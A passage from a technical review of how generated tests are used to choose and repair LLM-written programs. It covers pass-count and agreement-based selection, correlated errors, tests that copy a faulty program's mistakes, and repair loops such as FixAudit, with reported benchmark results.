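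| Set assumed correct | Other programs' passes on "sound" tests | Other programs' passes on "unsound" tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two adding programs | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1.20 × 10⁻¹² |
| Multiplying program | 6 of 12 | 2 of 3 | 1.15 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Power program | 4 of 6 | 6 of 9 | 1.24 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the adding programs are correct, only ten results from wrong programs are left to chance, compared with 15 under either of the other verdicts. That difference outweighs the multiplying program's higher pass count.

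The more accurate B4's prior beliefs are, the closer it comes to the best possible rule. Chen, Hong and colleagues proved a limit on the error in terms of how far those beliefs are from the truth, but they did not find an error formula for B4 like the ones for pass counts and CodeT. B4's relative advantage over CodeT rose from 6–8% to 10–12% on tasks where fewer than half of the programs were correct.

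### Tests that are not independent

All of these results assume that each test is a fresh, independent piece of evidence. Tests from one model for one task are unlikely to be, since a misreading that spoils one test can spoil many. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the number of tests with a smaller *effective* number. If the results of any two tests have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula for it is

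m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Correlation between tests leaves the average lead unchanged but makes the result less certain, so a positive μ helps less than the theorem predicts. With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 tests are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, 1,000 are equivalent to fewer than 20, and adding more never raises the equivalent above 20. For μ = 0.11, the chance that the correct program wins would then level off at roughly 0.84 instead of approaching 1.

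The average lead can also differ from task to task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *ACES* with about 200 programs and 500 tests per task, all written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They looked only at tasks with both correct and wrong programs, and ignored tests that gave every program the same result. The average lead was zero or negative on 52 of the 239 such tasks in the MBPP benchmark. More tests of the same kind cannot help on those tasks, even if the average over the whole benchmark is good.

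On harder problems, pass-count selection can do worse than a single attempt. On LeetCodeDataset, a set of competition-style tasks, selection solved 17.1% with programs and tests from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, while a single attempt solved 20.7%. Selection was also slightly worse for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, but better for the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model.

### Errors that programs share

In the model, every wrong program has the same chance b of passing an unsound test, whatever the program and the test have in common. If the same misreading of the task leads to both, b rises and μ falls. This violation of the model's assumptions is the most harmful one, because it can change the sign of μ as well as its size. Language models' errors tend to coincide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), for example, a majority vote of nine model judges was right 72.0% of the time, while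 independent errors would have given about 94%.

B4 is vulnerable to this too, because it starts from a prior belief that b is small, and Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a misread task can make b large. Adding a second multiplying program to the sum example reverses the result, and with the same settings the multiplying set then scores about 38 times as high as the adding set.

Wrong programs can also share errors with each other but not with the tests, and the effect depends on the selection rule. Duplicates do no extra damage when programs are ranked by pass counts. If the 40 wrong programs in the earlier calculation all behaved identically, they would count as one, and the correct programs would outscore it about 91% of the time instead of 3%. CodeT and B4 reward agreement, so under those rules the same 40 programs would form one large set that could easily outscore the correct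 one. Drawing programs from several models does not fully solve the problem, since *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) notes that even different models make correlated errors.

### More than one correct behavior

The model also assumes that all correct programs behave alike, but some tasks accept several answers, and a test that stores only one of them fails correct programs that return another. Descriptions can also leave unusual cases open, and if the ground-truth tests don't check those cases, programs that count as correct can disagree on them.

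Let r be the chance that a correct program passes a sound test, and s the chance that it passes an unsound one. The lead becomes

μ = q(r − a) + (1 − q)(s − b),

which is the earlier formula when r = 1 and s = 0. With the simulation's values for q, a and b, lowering r from 1 to 0.6 turns μ from 0.11 to −0.01. Rules that group programs suffer in another way, since correct programs that disagree on one test end up in separate, smaller sets.

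A larger s has the opposite effect. In the original model, an unsound test can only hurt a correct program, but if some correct programs pass it, the test can help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues construct an example of a test that contradicts the reference behavior but is passed by two of three correct programs and only one of five wrong ones. Its lead is 0.67 − 0.20 = 0.47, and a filter that removed every unsound test would discard it.

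### Giving tests different weights

Since tests differ in how much they help, a rule could give the better ones more weight, but it would have to identify them without knowing which programs are correct. The ACES method sets one test aside and ranks the programs by their passes on all the others. It then measures how often a program that passed the test ranks above one that failed it. The test gets a positive weight if this happens more than half the time, which means it agrees with the rest, and no weight otherwise.

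With GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs and tests, a single attempt solved 58.8% of HumanEval+ tasks and pass-count selection solved 69.5%. The weighted count solved 71.3%, and a version that keeps updating the weights as the ranking improves solved 74.4%. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B on LeetCodeDataset, plain pass counts did worse than a single attempt. The weighted count reversed that loss, solving 25.0%, but the updating version solved 19.7%, which was below a single attempt.

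Sun, Zhang and colleagues proved that, on average, this comparison separates helpful from misleading tests if the remaining tests rank correct programs above wrong ones more often than not. If the remaining tests more often rank wrong programs higher, the method rewards misleading tests and drops helpful ones.

The sum example shows how this can happen. The leads of its five tests, averaged over the two wrong programs, add up to zero. The test that expects 3 for the inputs 1 and 2 is the only one that both adding programs pass and both wrong programs fail. The multiplying program ranks first on the other tests, so this test appears to disagree with the consensus and gets no weight, and the method picks the multiplying program. On the 52 MBPP tasks where the average lead was zero or negative, the weighted count solved 9 and the updating version solved 16.

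## Tests that repeat the program's mistake

A generated test exposes a wrong program only if the test is right where the program is wrong. When both are based on the same misreading of the task, the program passes, which looks like evidence that it is correct. This *shared misunderstanding* raises b, the chance that a wrong program passes an unsound test, and so can make additional tests harmful.

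A shared misunderstanding can arise in three ways:

- **Ambiguity.** The task description allows two readings, and the solver and the test writer both settle on the one the user did not mean.
- **Repeated misreading.** The description is clear, but the same model misunderstands it twice, once when writing the program and again when writing the test.
- **Copying.** The test writer sees the faulty program and takes the program's output as the expected output.

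The remedy depends on where the mistake comes from. A test writer that never sees the program cannot copy its mistakes, for example, but can still misread the task.

### A task with two readings

One HumanEval task asks for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers in ascending order if the "sum(first index value, last index value)" is odd and in descending order if it is even. The quoted phrase is supposed to mean the first number plus the last, but it could also mean the sum of all the numbers in the list.

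For the list 2, 1, 4, the first and last numbers add up to 6, which is even, so the right answer is 4, 2, 1. The other reading adds up the whole list and gets 7, which is odd, so its answer is 1, 2, 4. The two readings agree whenever the numbers in between add up to an even number, and as a result many tests don't distinguish them.

In the CodeT experiments, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found four programs that wrongly added up the whole list and passed 138 tests. Three programs correctly added only the first and last numbers, and these passed 158 tests. CodeT's square-root rule scored the wrong group higher, 276 to 274, because its one extra program outweighed the correct group's 20 extra tests.

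With code-cushman-001 as the solver, CodeT ranked the wrong group of programs first on 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks even though the solver had written a correct program. The solver wrote at least one correct program for about 127 tasks, so CodeT failed on roughly four in ten of the tasks it could have gotten right.

The researchers examined the 53 failures by hand and attributed 20% to ambiguous descriptions, unusual cases that the tests did not cover, missing import statements and similar problems. They attributed the rest to the model's failure to understand the description. Ambiguity was therefore the smaller problem for this 2022 model. A stronger model should misread fewer clear descriptions, but the ambiguous ones would remain ambiguous.

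### One model, the same misreading twice

The table shows the sorting task and three others from the same experiments.

| Task | What the wrong programs do | Wrong group | Correct group | CodeT's scores (wrong, correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by the first and last numbers | Add up the whole list | 4 programs, 138 tests | 3 programs, 158 tests | 276, 274 |
| Is the length of a text a prime number? | Treat 1 as prime | 20 programs, 205 tests | 9 programs, 222 tests | 917, 666 |
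| Smallest sum of a run of neighboring numbers | Restart the running total at the wrong moment | 16 programs, 102 tests | 7 programs, 96 tests | 408, 254 |
| Does a bank balance ever fall below zero? | Look for any withdrawal | 6 programs, 255 tests | 79 programs, 248 tests | 625, 2,204 |

In the first two tasks, the correct programs pass more tests than the wrong ones, and CodeT errs because of the number of programs. In the last two, the wrong programs pass more tests. At least six tests in the third task and seven in the fourth must expect the same incorrect output that the wrong programs produce.

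The third task is the clearest case of a repeated misreading. One of the wrong programs keeps a running total and starts again whenever the total falls below zero. That works for finding the largest sum, but the task asks for the smallest. For the list −1, −2, the program returns −2 instead of −3. The model wrote more programs and more tests that fit the misreading than the correct reading, so pass counts, group size and CodeT all favor the wrong group. In the bank task, the tests also favor the wrong group, but CodeT still chooses correctly because the right group has 79 programs and the wrong one has six.

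A model could easily repeat some of its programming mistakes in its tests. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) sorted the errors of GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder by type. About 30% were wrong or missing conditions, and another 2.5% came from counting positions differently from the task. A model that counts from 0 when the task counts from 1 may well do the same when it works out a test's expected output.

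### Whether different authors make different mistakes

A separate test writer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the solver. Suppose the solver misreads 20% of tasks. If the test writer also misreads 20%, but independently, both misread 4% of tasks and make the same mistake on even fewer. If the test writer instead repeats the solver's misreading 60% of the time, the two agree on a wrong answer for 12% of tasks.

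Software engineers studied the same problem in people long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several programmers write separate versions of the same program, and the system takes a vote among the versions' outputs. The method assumes that the versions seldom fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986 with 27 programmers from two universities. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programmers worked from one specification, for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and did not communicate. Their versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

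*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes such failures to shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar reasoning. Later work on N-version programming also identified omissions in the specification as a cause. But Les Hatton showed that several versions can still make a system more reliable when their failures are not independent. The same should hold for tests, since a second author who shares half of the solver's mistakes can still catch the other half.

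Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models' answers to multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong.

| Collection of results | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |

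Choosing a model from another company helped only a little. After the researchers accounted for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2.2 points more often on HELM. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. So replacing one strong model with another may reduce shared errors less than one would expect from their different names.

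The team also used one model's answers to grade the others. The grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. In the same way, a generated test with a wrong expected output will pass a program that produces the same wrong output.

These percentages do not carry over directly to code. A multiple-choice question on HELM has only three wrong answers, while a program can be wrong in many more ways, so two wrong programs rarely match by chance. But there is evidence that models' coding errors also cluster. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mapped the error patterns of programs written by models and by people. The models' errors fell close together, while the people's were spread widely.

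The same team submitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to the practice site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench took its expected outputs from trusted solutions, so the fault lay in its tests' inputs, which didn't trigger these errors. Programmers and test writers can therefore overlook the same cases, as well as make the same mistakes about the correct answer.

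### What a different model adds as test writer

In the CodeT experiments, CodeGen gained much more than code-cushman-001 from using tests written by code-davinci-002 instead of its own. This might be because CodeGen came from another company, so its mistakes may be more independent of those in the tests. But CodeGen's own tests were also much worse, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of independence from the effect of better tests.

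A more capable test writer does not always help. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) kept 500 candidate programs per task fixed and replaced a 7-billion-parameter test writer with a 32-billion-parameter one. CodeT's accuracy changed by only 0.5 percentage points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. Both models' tests seemed to leave out the same behaviors, which would have separated some wrong programs from correct ones.

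Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, compared test writers from two companies more directly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote five separate test suites for each of four Python modules. Otterson planted small faults in the code and recorded which ones survived each suite. Otterson then gave the same surviving faults to Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and each model wrote more tests to catch them.

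Claude caught 78% of the surviving faults on average, and GPT-5.6 Terra caught 17.8 percentage points more, with an uncertainty range of 3.9 to 34.7 points. The difference falls to 12.9 points without one run in which Claude produced no usable tests, because one reply broke the required format and another reached the length limit. On one module, GPT-5.6 Terra did better in all five runs, catching all ten surviving faults in four of them and seven in the other, while Claude caught exactly five every time.

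An earlier experiment by Otterson seemed to show a very large advantage for GPT-5.6 Terra over Claude. Most of that advantage disappeared after Otterson found that a length limit had been cutting off Claude's longer replies. In the corrected comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra's tests caught five faults that Claude's missed, while Claude's caught none that GPT-5.6 Terra's missed. The difference was too small to be statistically significant.

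Otterson's results suggest that a second model can find gaps that the first one leaves. They do not measure how often two models misread a task in the same way, because Otterson discarded every test that failed on the original code, including any whose expected output came from misreading the task.

### Copying the faulty program

Many test-writing tools show the model the program, and most people who ask a coding assistant for tests do so after it has written the code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much this order matters, using five models and three benchmarks of Python tasks: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench has 1,140 tasks that draw on 139 libraries.

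The researchers first collected faulty programs:

1. Each model wrote ten programs per task from the description alone.
2. The researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's own tests and kept those that ran without crashing but returned at least one wrong output.
3. They discarded programs that failed more than half of the tests, since almost any test would catch them.
4. For each task, they kept the program that failed the fewest tests.

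The models then wrote tests after seeing only the task description, only the faulty program, or both. Each attempt took place in a new conversation. A model could repair tests that did not compile, but it received no feedback on whether the program passed them, so it could not adjust an expected output to make a failing test pass. A suite counted as detecting the fault if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

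Another experiment imitated ordinary use of a coding assistant. The researchers began a conversation with a request for a program, inserted the selected faulty program as the model's reply, and then asked the model for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. The table shows each model's drop in percentage points.

| Model | Faulty program added to the description | Tests requested in the same conversation |
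|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Adding the description did little to correct the program's influence. Models that saw both detected only 1.9 points more faults than models that saw the program alone, a difference that was not significant.

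Three common prompting techniques did not help either. One had the models summarize the program before testing it, another had them reason step by step, and the third had them check their finished tests by answering questions about them. When the models could see the program, the tests they wrote with these techniques scored roughly 13 to 16 points lower on fault detection than tests from a plain request based on the description.

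Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explained the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the checking questions and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was mostly above 95% and fell below that mainly when models saw only the program. The inputs in tests written from the description often triggered the fewest faults, but those tests detected the most. The other tests triggered faults but still passed, which suggests that their expected outputs were wrong, though the researchers did not check those outputs directly.

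Tests written from the description also kept their advantage when the description was poor. On MBPP, the researchers repeated the experiment with three sets of deliberately vague or altered descriptions. Tests written from these still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests by models that saw the program and the original description.

However, avoiding copying removes only one source of error, and even the best condition missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had deliberately chosen faults that were hard to catch, and the models that wrote the tests may also have misread some tasks in ways that matched the programs' mistakes.

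### The same effect in older models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found a similar effect in 11 earlier models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They used 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS for which at least one model had written a wrong program, and varied what the model writing the tests saw. The table gives the share of sound tests, averaged over the three benchmarks.

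| What the test writer saw | Sound tests |
|---|---|
| Description and correct program | 73.9% |
| Description only | 72.4% |
| Correct program only | 62.3% |
| Description and faulty program | 47.1% |
| Faulty program only | 47.0% |

Showing the model a correct program along with the description improved its tests only a little, while showing it a faulty one made them much worse. As in the 2026 experiments, the description barely helped once the model had seen the faulty program.

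The researchers also looked for tests that accepted the faulty behavior. Tests written from the faulty program alone passed on that program 34.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% on the same program for tests written from the correct program alone. Some of these passes are harmless, because a faulty program gives the right output for many inputs. The difference of 8.5 percentage points is therefore a better indication of how often tests copy the program's mistake than either figure alone.

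On APPS, the increase was much larger for the strongest models. The share rose from 29.6% to 55.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 26.1% to 49.7% for GPT-4. Stronger models may copy the error more faithfully because they can work out more accurately what the faulty program returns.

Faulty code harmed a model's tests less when the model had written the code itself. Replacing a correct program with a faulty one lowered the share of sound tests by 17.1 points on average when the faulty code came from elsewhere, and by 8.5 points when the test writer had written it. This is evidence against the idea that a model is most easily misled by its own work.

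The effect also appeared in real software, although the evidence is limited. The team tried 993 bugs from two collections, but in most cases the models wrote no correct tests from either version of the code. On the remaining 41 bugs, test suites written from the corrected code detected 13.5% of them, and suites written from the buggy code detected 7.1%.

### Why seeing the program can also help

Some results seem to contradict these. Otterson's models caught most of the remaining faults after seeing them, and models that learn to write tests by trying to break faulty programs benefit from seeing those programs. Even in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet was better at catching a faulty program when it saw the program alongside the description.

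| Benchmark | Sound tests, description only | Sound tests, faulty program added | Faulty programs caught, description only | Faulty programs caught, faulty program added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 63.4% | 92.9% | 97.6% |
| MBPP | 69.3% | 49.2% | 79.8% | 81.7% |
| APPS | 53.5% | 37.0% | 84.9% | 87.8% |

When the model saw the program, fewer of its tests were sound, but the sound ones caught more of the faulty programs. A test consists of an input and an expected output. Seeing the code can help a model choose inputs that the program may handle badly, but it can also lead the model to expect the wrong output. A suite can still catch a fault when many of its tests are wrong, because it needs only one sound test that exposes the fault.

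This worked only for some models. Across all 11, adding the faulty program lowered the share of faulty programs caught by an average of 4 to 7 points, depending on the benchmark. The difficulty of the faults also matters. Huang and colleagues picked wrong programs at random, and many were easy to catch, while Konstantinou and colleagues picked the ones that failed the fewest tests. When only a few unusual inputs expose a fault, tests that copy the program's output on just those inputs will miss it.

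Checking tests against a trusted program removes most of the risk that they repeat the tested program's mistake. Otterson could discard tests that failed on the original code, and in training, a check against a reference solution can catch a copied output before the model is rewarded for it. The test writer can then still look at the tested program to see where it might fail. A user with a new task has no trusted program to check against, but the model could still see the program when it chooses inputs and not when it works out the expected outputs. Huang and colleagues' analysis of GPT-4's wrong tests on HumanEval suggests that the expected outputs are what most need protecting. When the model had seen the description and a faulty program, 97.9% of its wrong tests had a wrong expected output, and only 2.1% had an invalid input.

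### Remedies and their limits

No single remedy deals with all three causes. The table shows what each one can be expected to do.

| Remedy | Ambiguity | Repeated misreading | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests first, in a new conversation | Does not help | Does not help | Prevents it |
| Use a different model for the tests | Helps little | Helps if the models' errors differ | Helps only if the program stays hidden |
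| Use trusted examples or tests from people | Settles the cases they cover | Exposes it in the cases they cover | Exposes it in the cases they cover |
| Ask the user | Settles it, if the question reaches the unclear point | Helps if some programs read the task correctly | Helps if the question covers a faulty output |

Writing the tests first takes almost no extra effort, and the 2026 experiments support it for all five models. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) describes a way to improve such tests without a trusted program. The method generates tests from the description, improves the candidate programs, and then discards tests that the programs and the other tests do not support. This last step made tests 7% to 39% more likely to be valid. But a filter that relies on agreement will also keep a wrong test if most programs share its mistake.

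Trusted examples bring in information from outside the model. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues restored the worked examples they had deleted from the HumanEval descriptions, the share of tasks CodeT solved rose from 44.5% to 58.6% with code-cushman-001 and from 65.8% to 74.8% with code-davinci-002. Single attempts hardly improved, so the examples helped mainly with choosing a program.

On harder problems, one example can be more useful than many generated tests. The researchers used code-davinci-002 to write programs and tests, added one worked example to each problem description, and compared four ways to choose a program.

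| Benchmark | One attempt | CodeT | Random choice among programs that pass the example | CodeT among programs that pass the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory | 29.3% | 47.3% | 43.6% | 49.6% |
| APPS, interview | 6.4% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| APPS, competition | 2.5% | 6.2% | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| CodeContests | 1.0% | 3.2% | 9.9% | 9.6% |

On CodeContests, checking programs against one trusted example solved three times as many problems as checking them against CodeT's generated tests. Adding CodeT afterwards did not help, which the researchers attributed to poor tests. But the example's value depends on the case it covers. In the sorting task, the list 2, 1, 4 distinguishes the two readings, while 2, 2, 4 does not.

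People can also supply the mistakes to look for. Ma and colleagues' *Rethinking Verification* describes SAGA, a system that gives a model both correct and incorrect human submissions and has it write test inputs. The expected outputs come from a trusted solution, so the model cannot pass errors from the faulty programs on to them. SAGA's tests detected 90.62% of wrong submissions and, for 32.58% of problems, rejected every known wrong one. The approach works only for problems that people have already solved.

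For existing software, *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) recommends asking a model for tests once a person has confirmed a bug and while a fix is under review. The model's input then includes a description of the bug and the fix, which give a trustworthy account of what was wrong. The paper also advises against replacing human-written tests, because they contain knowledge of the software's intended behavior that a model cannot infer from the code.

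Only the user can settle what an ambiguous description means. Chen and colleagues' study of coding mistakes cites ClarifyGPT, a method that has a model ask clarifying questions before it writes code. A system can choose what to ask by finding an input on which candidate programs disagree. In the sorting task, it could show the user the list [2, 1, 4] and ask whether the result should be [4, 2, 1] or [1, 2, 4]. The answer would decide between the two groups of programs.

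This works only if at least one candidate program is based on a correct reading of the task. Strong models often write programs that nearly all behave alike, as in the Gemini 3 experiments by Jiang and colleagues. When all the programs for a task are based on the same misreading, comparing their outputs gives the system no reason to ask.

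## Repairing programs with feedback from generated tests

No selection rule can return a correct program if every candidate is wrong. Repair can still succeed, because the solver changes a program after seeing how it fails. The basic loop has five steps:

1. The solver writes a program from the task description.
2. A test writer, often the same model, writes tests from that description.
3. The computer runs the program on the tests.
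4. If a test fails, the solver receives feedback about the failure.
5. The solver revises the program, or concludes that the test is wrong and revises or discards the test. The computer then runs the tests again.

The loop ends when the program passes every test or after a maximum number of rounds. S* debugs its candidate programs in a loop like this before comparing them.

Choosing the program that passes the most generated tests can work even when most of those tests are unsound. Repair is more vulnerable to unsound tests, because each one that a correct program fails can lead the solver to break that program.

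### A test that exposes a fault and a test that creates one

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (Tang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the failing test is right. Given a number X and a list of excluded numbers, the program must return the nearest number to X that is not on the list, or the smaller one if two are equally near. The answer may be zero or negative.

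The solver's first program never considered X itself. A failing public test, one of the examples that come with the task, exposed this error, and the solver fixed it. The revised program worked like this:

```python
def nearest_allowed(x, excluded):
    for distance in range(201):
        for number in (x - distance, x + distance):
            if number > 0 and number not in excluded:
                return number
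```

This version of the program passed every public test and 13 of 15 hidden ones, up from 10. But the condition `number > 0` wrongly rules out 0. A model given both the program and the description then wrote a test in which X is 1 and the only excluded number is 1. The numbers 0 and 2 are equally close to 1, so the expected output is 0, but the program skips 0 and returns 2. Given this failure, the solver changed `>` to `>=`, and the program passed all 15 hidden tests. It still never returns a negative number, which is correct only if 0 is never on the excluded list.

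In the opposite case, the program is right and the test is wrong. The HumanEval task `can_arrange` asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o wrote a correct program for this task, then a test whose expected output was 1 instead of 4. When the program failed the test, GPT-4o treated the test as correct, changed its reading of the task and made the program wrong.

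Such a mistake is easy to make. In the list 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the numbers fall at positions 1 and 4, so a model that looks for the first fall instead of the last would answer 1. The failure shows only that the program's output differs from the expected output, not whether the program or the test is wrong.

### What the feedback contains

Chen, Tao and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

- **Verdict.** The solver learns only that the program failed.
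- **Details.** The solver also sees the input, the expected output and the program's output or error message.
- **Trace.** The solver sees the input and the values of the program's variables after each block of code. It sees neither the expected output nor the verdict, so a wrong expected output cannot mislead it.

Four models each wrote ten tests per task and had up to two rounds of repair. The table shows the share of HumanEval+ tasks solved after the second round. The second results column shows the share solved when repair used the benchmark's trusted tests instead.

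| Model | One attempt | Trusted tests, details | Own tests, verdict | Own tests, details | Own tests, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

Repair helped all four models when the tests were trustworthy. When the models used tests they had written themselves, all four did worse than on their first attempt, whether the feedback was a bare verdict or included details. Detailed feedback worked better than a bare verdict when the tests were right, but worse when the models had written them, because the details include the tests' wrong expected outputs.

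GPT-4o got 89.8% of the expected outputs right in the tests it wrote for HumanEval, but only 59.2% of its test suites were entirely correct, and one wrong test is enough to start a repair. It also solved 92.1% of the tasks at the first attempt, judged by the original HumanEval tests. If the faulty suites were spread evenly over the tasks, about 38% of tasks would have a correct program that fails a wrong test, while at most 8% would have a wrong program to fix. Faulty suites probably cluster on the tasks that the model gets wrong, so the real imbalance is smaller. Still, the researchers found that on HumanEval and MBPP a failure more often came from a wrong test than from a wrong program.

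On harder tasks, more of the programs are wrong, so a failed test is more likely to indicate a real bug. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o rose from 46.0% to 49.1% with verdicts alone, and from 33.1% to 40.0% on the medium-difficulty problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 55.8%, and the two open models lost one to two and a half points. Trace feedback gave all four models small gains of 0.5 to 1.6 points on LiveCodeBench, but on MBPP+ it helped two models and hurt the other two. Trace feedback depends on the solver's ability to notice a fault from the values in the trace, without a correct answer to compare them with.

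### Deciding which side to change

The simplest loops always change the program when a generated test fails. Reflexion, a 2023 method, has the model write a short reflection on each failure and use it in the next attempt. Chen, Tao and colleagues point out that Reflexion checked each program against the hidden ground-truth tests before repairing it. This kept wrong generated tests from leading the model to break correct programs. Ordinary users don't have the hidden tests, so Reflexion's published gains are a poor guide to what they would get.

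AlphaCodium, a 2024 system, starts with the public tests, which are trustworthy, then moves to generated ones. It keeps the tests that the program has already passed as *anchors*, which any later revision must still pass. A wrong test can therefore change the program only in ways that the anchors allow. How much this helps depends on what the anchors cover. In the `can_arrange` task, an anchor that uses the list 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 would not catch a program that looks for the first fall instead of the last, because the list has only one fall.

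A loop can also show the solver a failing test without requiring the program to pass it. The solver then has to judge whether the failure comes from a real fault in the program, which is hard if the same model wrote both the program and the test. Tang and colleagues' experiments show that training can improve this judgment.

### Whether a solver follows the tests it sees

Even a correct test is useful for repair only if the solver infers the rule behind it. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* measured this with deliberately vague descriptions, such as "remove duplicates from a list". For the list 3, 1, 3, 2, one set of tests expected 3, 1, 2, which keeps the original order, and another expected 1, 2, 3, which sorts the numbers. Each model wrote one program from each set and succeeded only if both programs followed their own set's rule on new inputs.

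The experiment covered 20 pairs of rules, with six sets of inputs for each. The table also shows results on HumanEval+ when the prompt contained correct or deliberately wrong expected outputs.

| Model | Followed both rules | HumanEval+, correct outputs | HumanEval+, wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.8% | 94.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 60.6% | 94.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2% | 83.7% | 74.1% |
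| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.1% | 81.5% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 11.1% | 72.2% | 64.1% |

The two 27-billion-parameter models always wrote a correct program when the description stated the rule in words, so their failures with tests came from not inferring the rule. They also favored a default reading. With tests, Qwen3.8-27B followed the first rule of each pair in 95.6% of cases and the second in 70.3%. Without tests, it chose the first rule 81.4% of the time.

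The models that followed tests best also lost the most when the tests were wrong. Five models are too few to establish that one causes the other, but the pattern suggests that models that respond more strongly to feedback need more reliable tests.

The researchers also asked whether tests that catch more faults make better examples. They chose two sets of three tests for each of 180 tasks. The stronger set caught 92.3% of a collection of faulty programs, and the weaker set caught 62.0%. Showing a model the stronger set instead of the weaker one changed the share of tasks it solved by between −0.6 and +1.1 percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Almost all the faulty programs contained planted faults, so the result might differ for mistakes that models make themselves. The tests were also part of the original prompt, whereas in a repair loop the model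 sees a test that its own program has just failed, which is more specific information.

### A fixer and an auditor

FixAudit, the system of Tang and colleagues, trains one model for two roles. The *Fixer* revises a program after seeing a failing test. The *Auditor* reads the revised program and writes a new test meant to break it. The nearest-number example comes from this system. Training has four stages:

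1. The model practices predicting what a given program returns and working out the right output from a description alone.
2. The Fixer practices on failing public tests. It earns a reward of 1 if the new program passes the failing test and still passes every test that the old one passed, and 0 otherwise.
3. The Auditor practices writing tests for the Fixer's programs.
4. The Fixer practices again, this time with the Auditor's tests.

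The Auditor's reward for a test is

V × (0.5E + 0.5F).

V is 1 if the test's expected output matches the reference solution's output, and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the test exposes a fault in the program under repair, and F is the number of other attempted repairs of the same task that the test shows to be faulty. A test with a wrong expected output therefore scores zero, even if the program fails it.

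In the last stage, the Fixer's reward depends on how many more of the hidden ground-truth tests the new program passes than the old one did. The reward is zero if the new program fails any test that the old one passed. The new program does not have to pass the Auditor's test.

At inference time, the system runs up to five cycles. In each cycle, it writes a program, repairs it based on the public tests, gets a new test from the Auditor and repairs the program again. Among the programs that pass all public tests, it returns the one that passes the most Auditor tests. The table shows the average share of tasks solved on APPS, CodeContests, xCodeEval and LiveCodeBench. Unless the table gives another size, the model is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

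| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 13.4% |
| Repair from test feedback, no training | 14.6% |
| CURE, which trains the solver and test writer and selects by pass count | 23.1% |
| One attempt by the 32-billion-parameter model | 25.2% |
| FixAudit | 34.7% |
| FixAudit, Auditor cannot see the program | 30.0% |
| FixAudit, Fixer must pass the Auditor's test | 31.1% |
| FixAudit, only the first Fixer stage | 26.3% |

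Repair without training added just over a point, consistent with the results for self-written tests. Letting the Auditor read the program helped, although models that see a faulty program usually write worse tests. Training may explain the difference, because it doesn't reward the Auditor for copying a wrong output.

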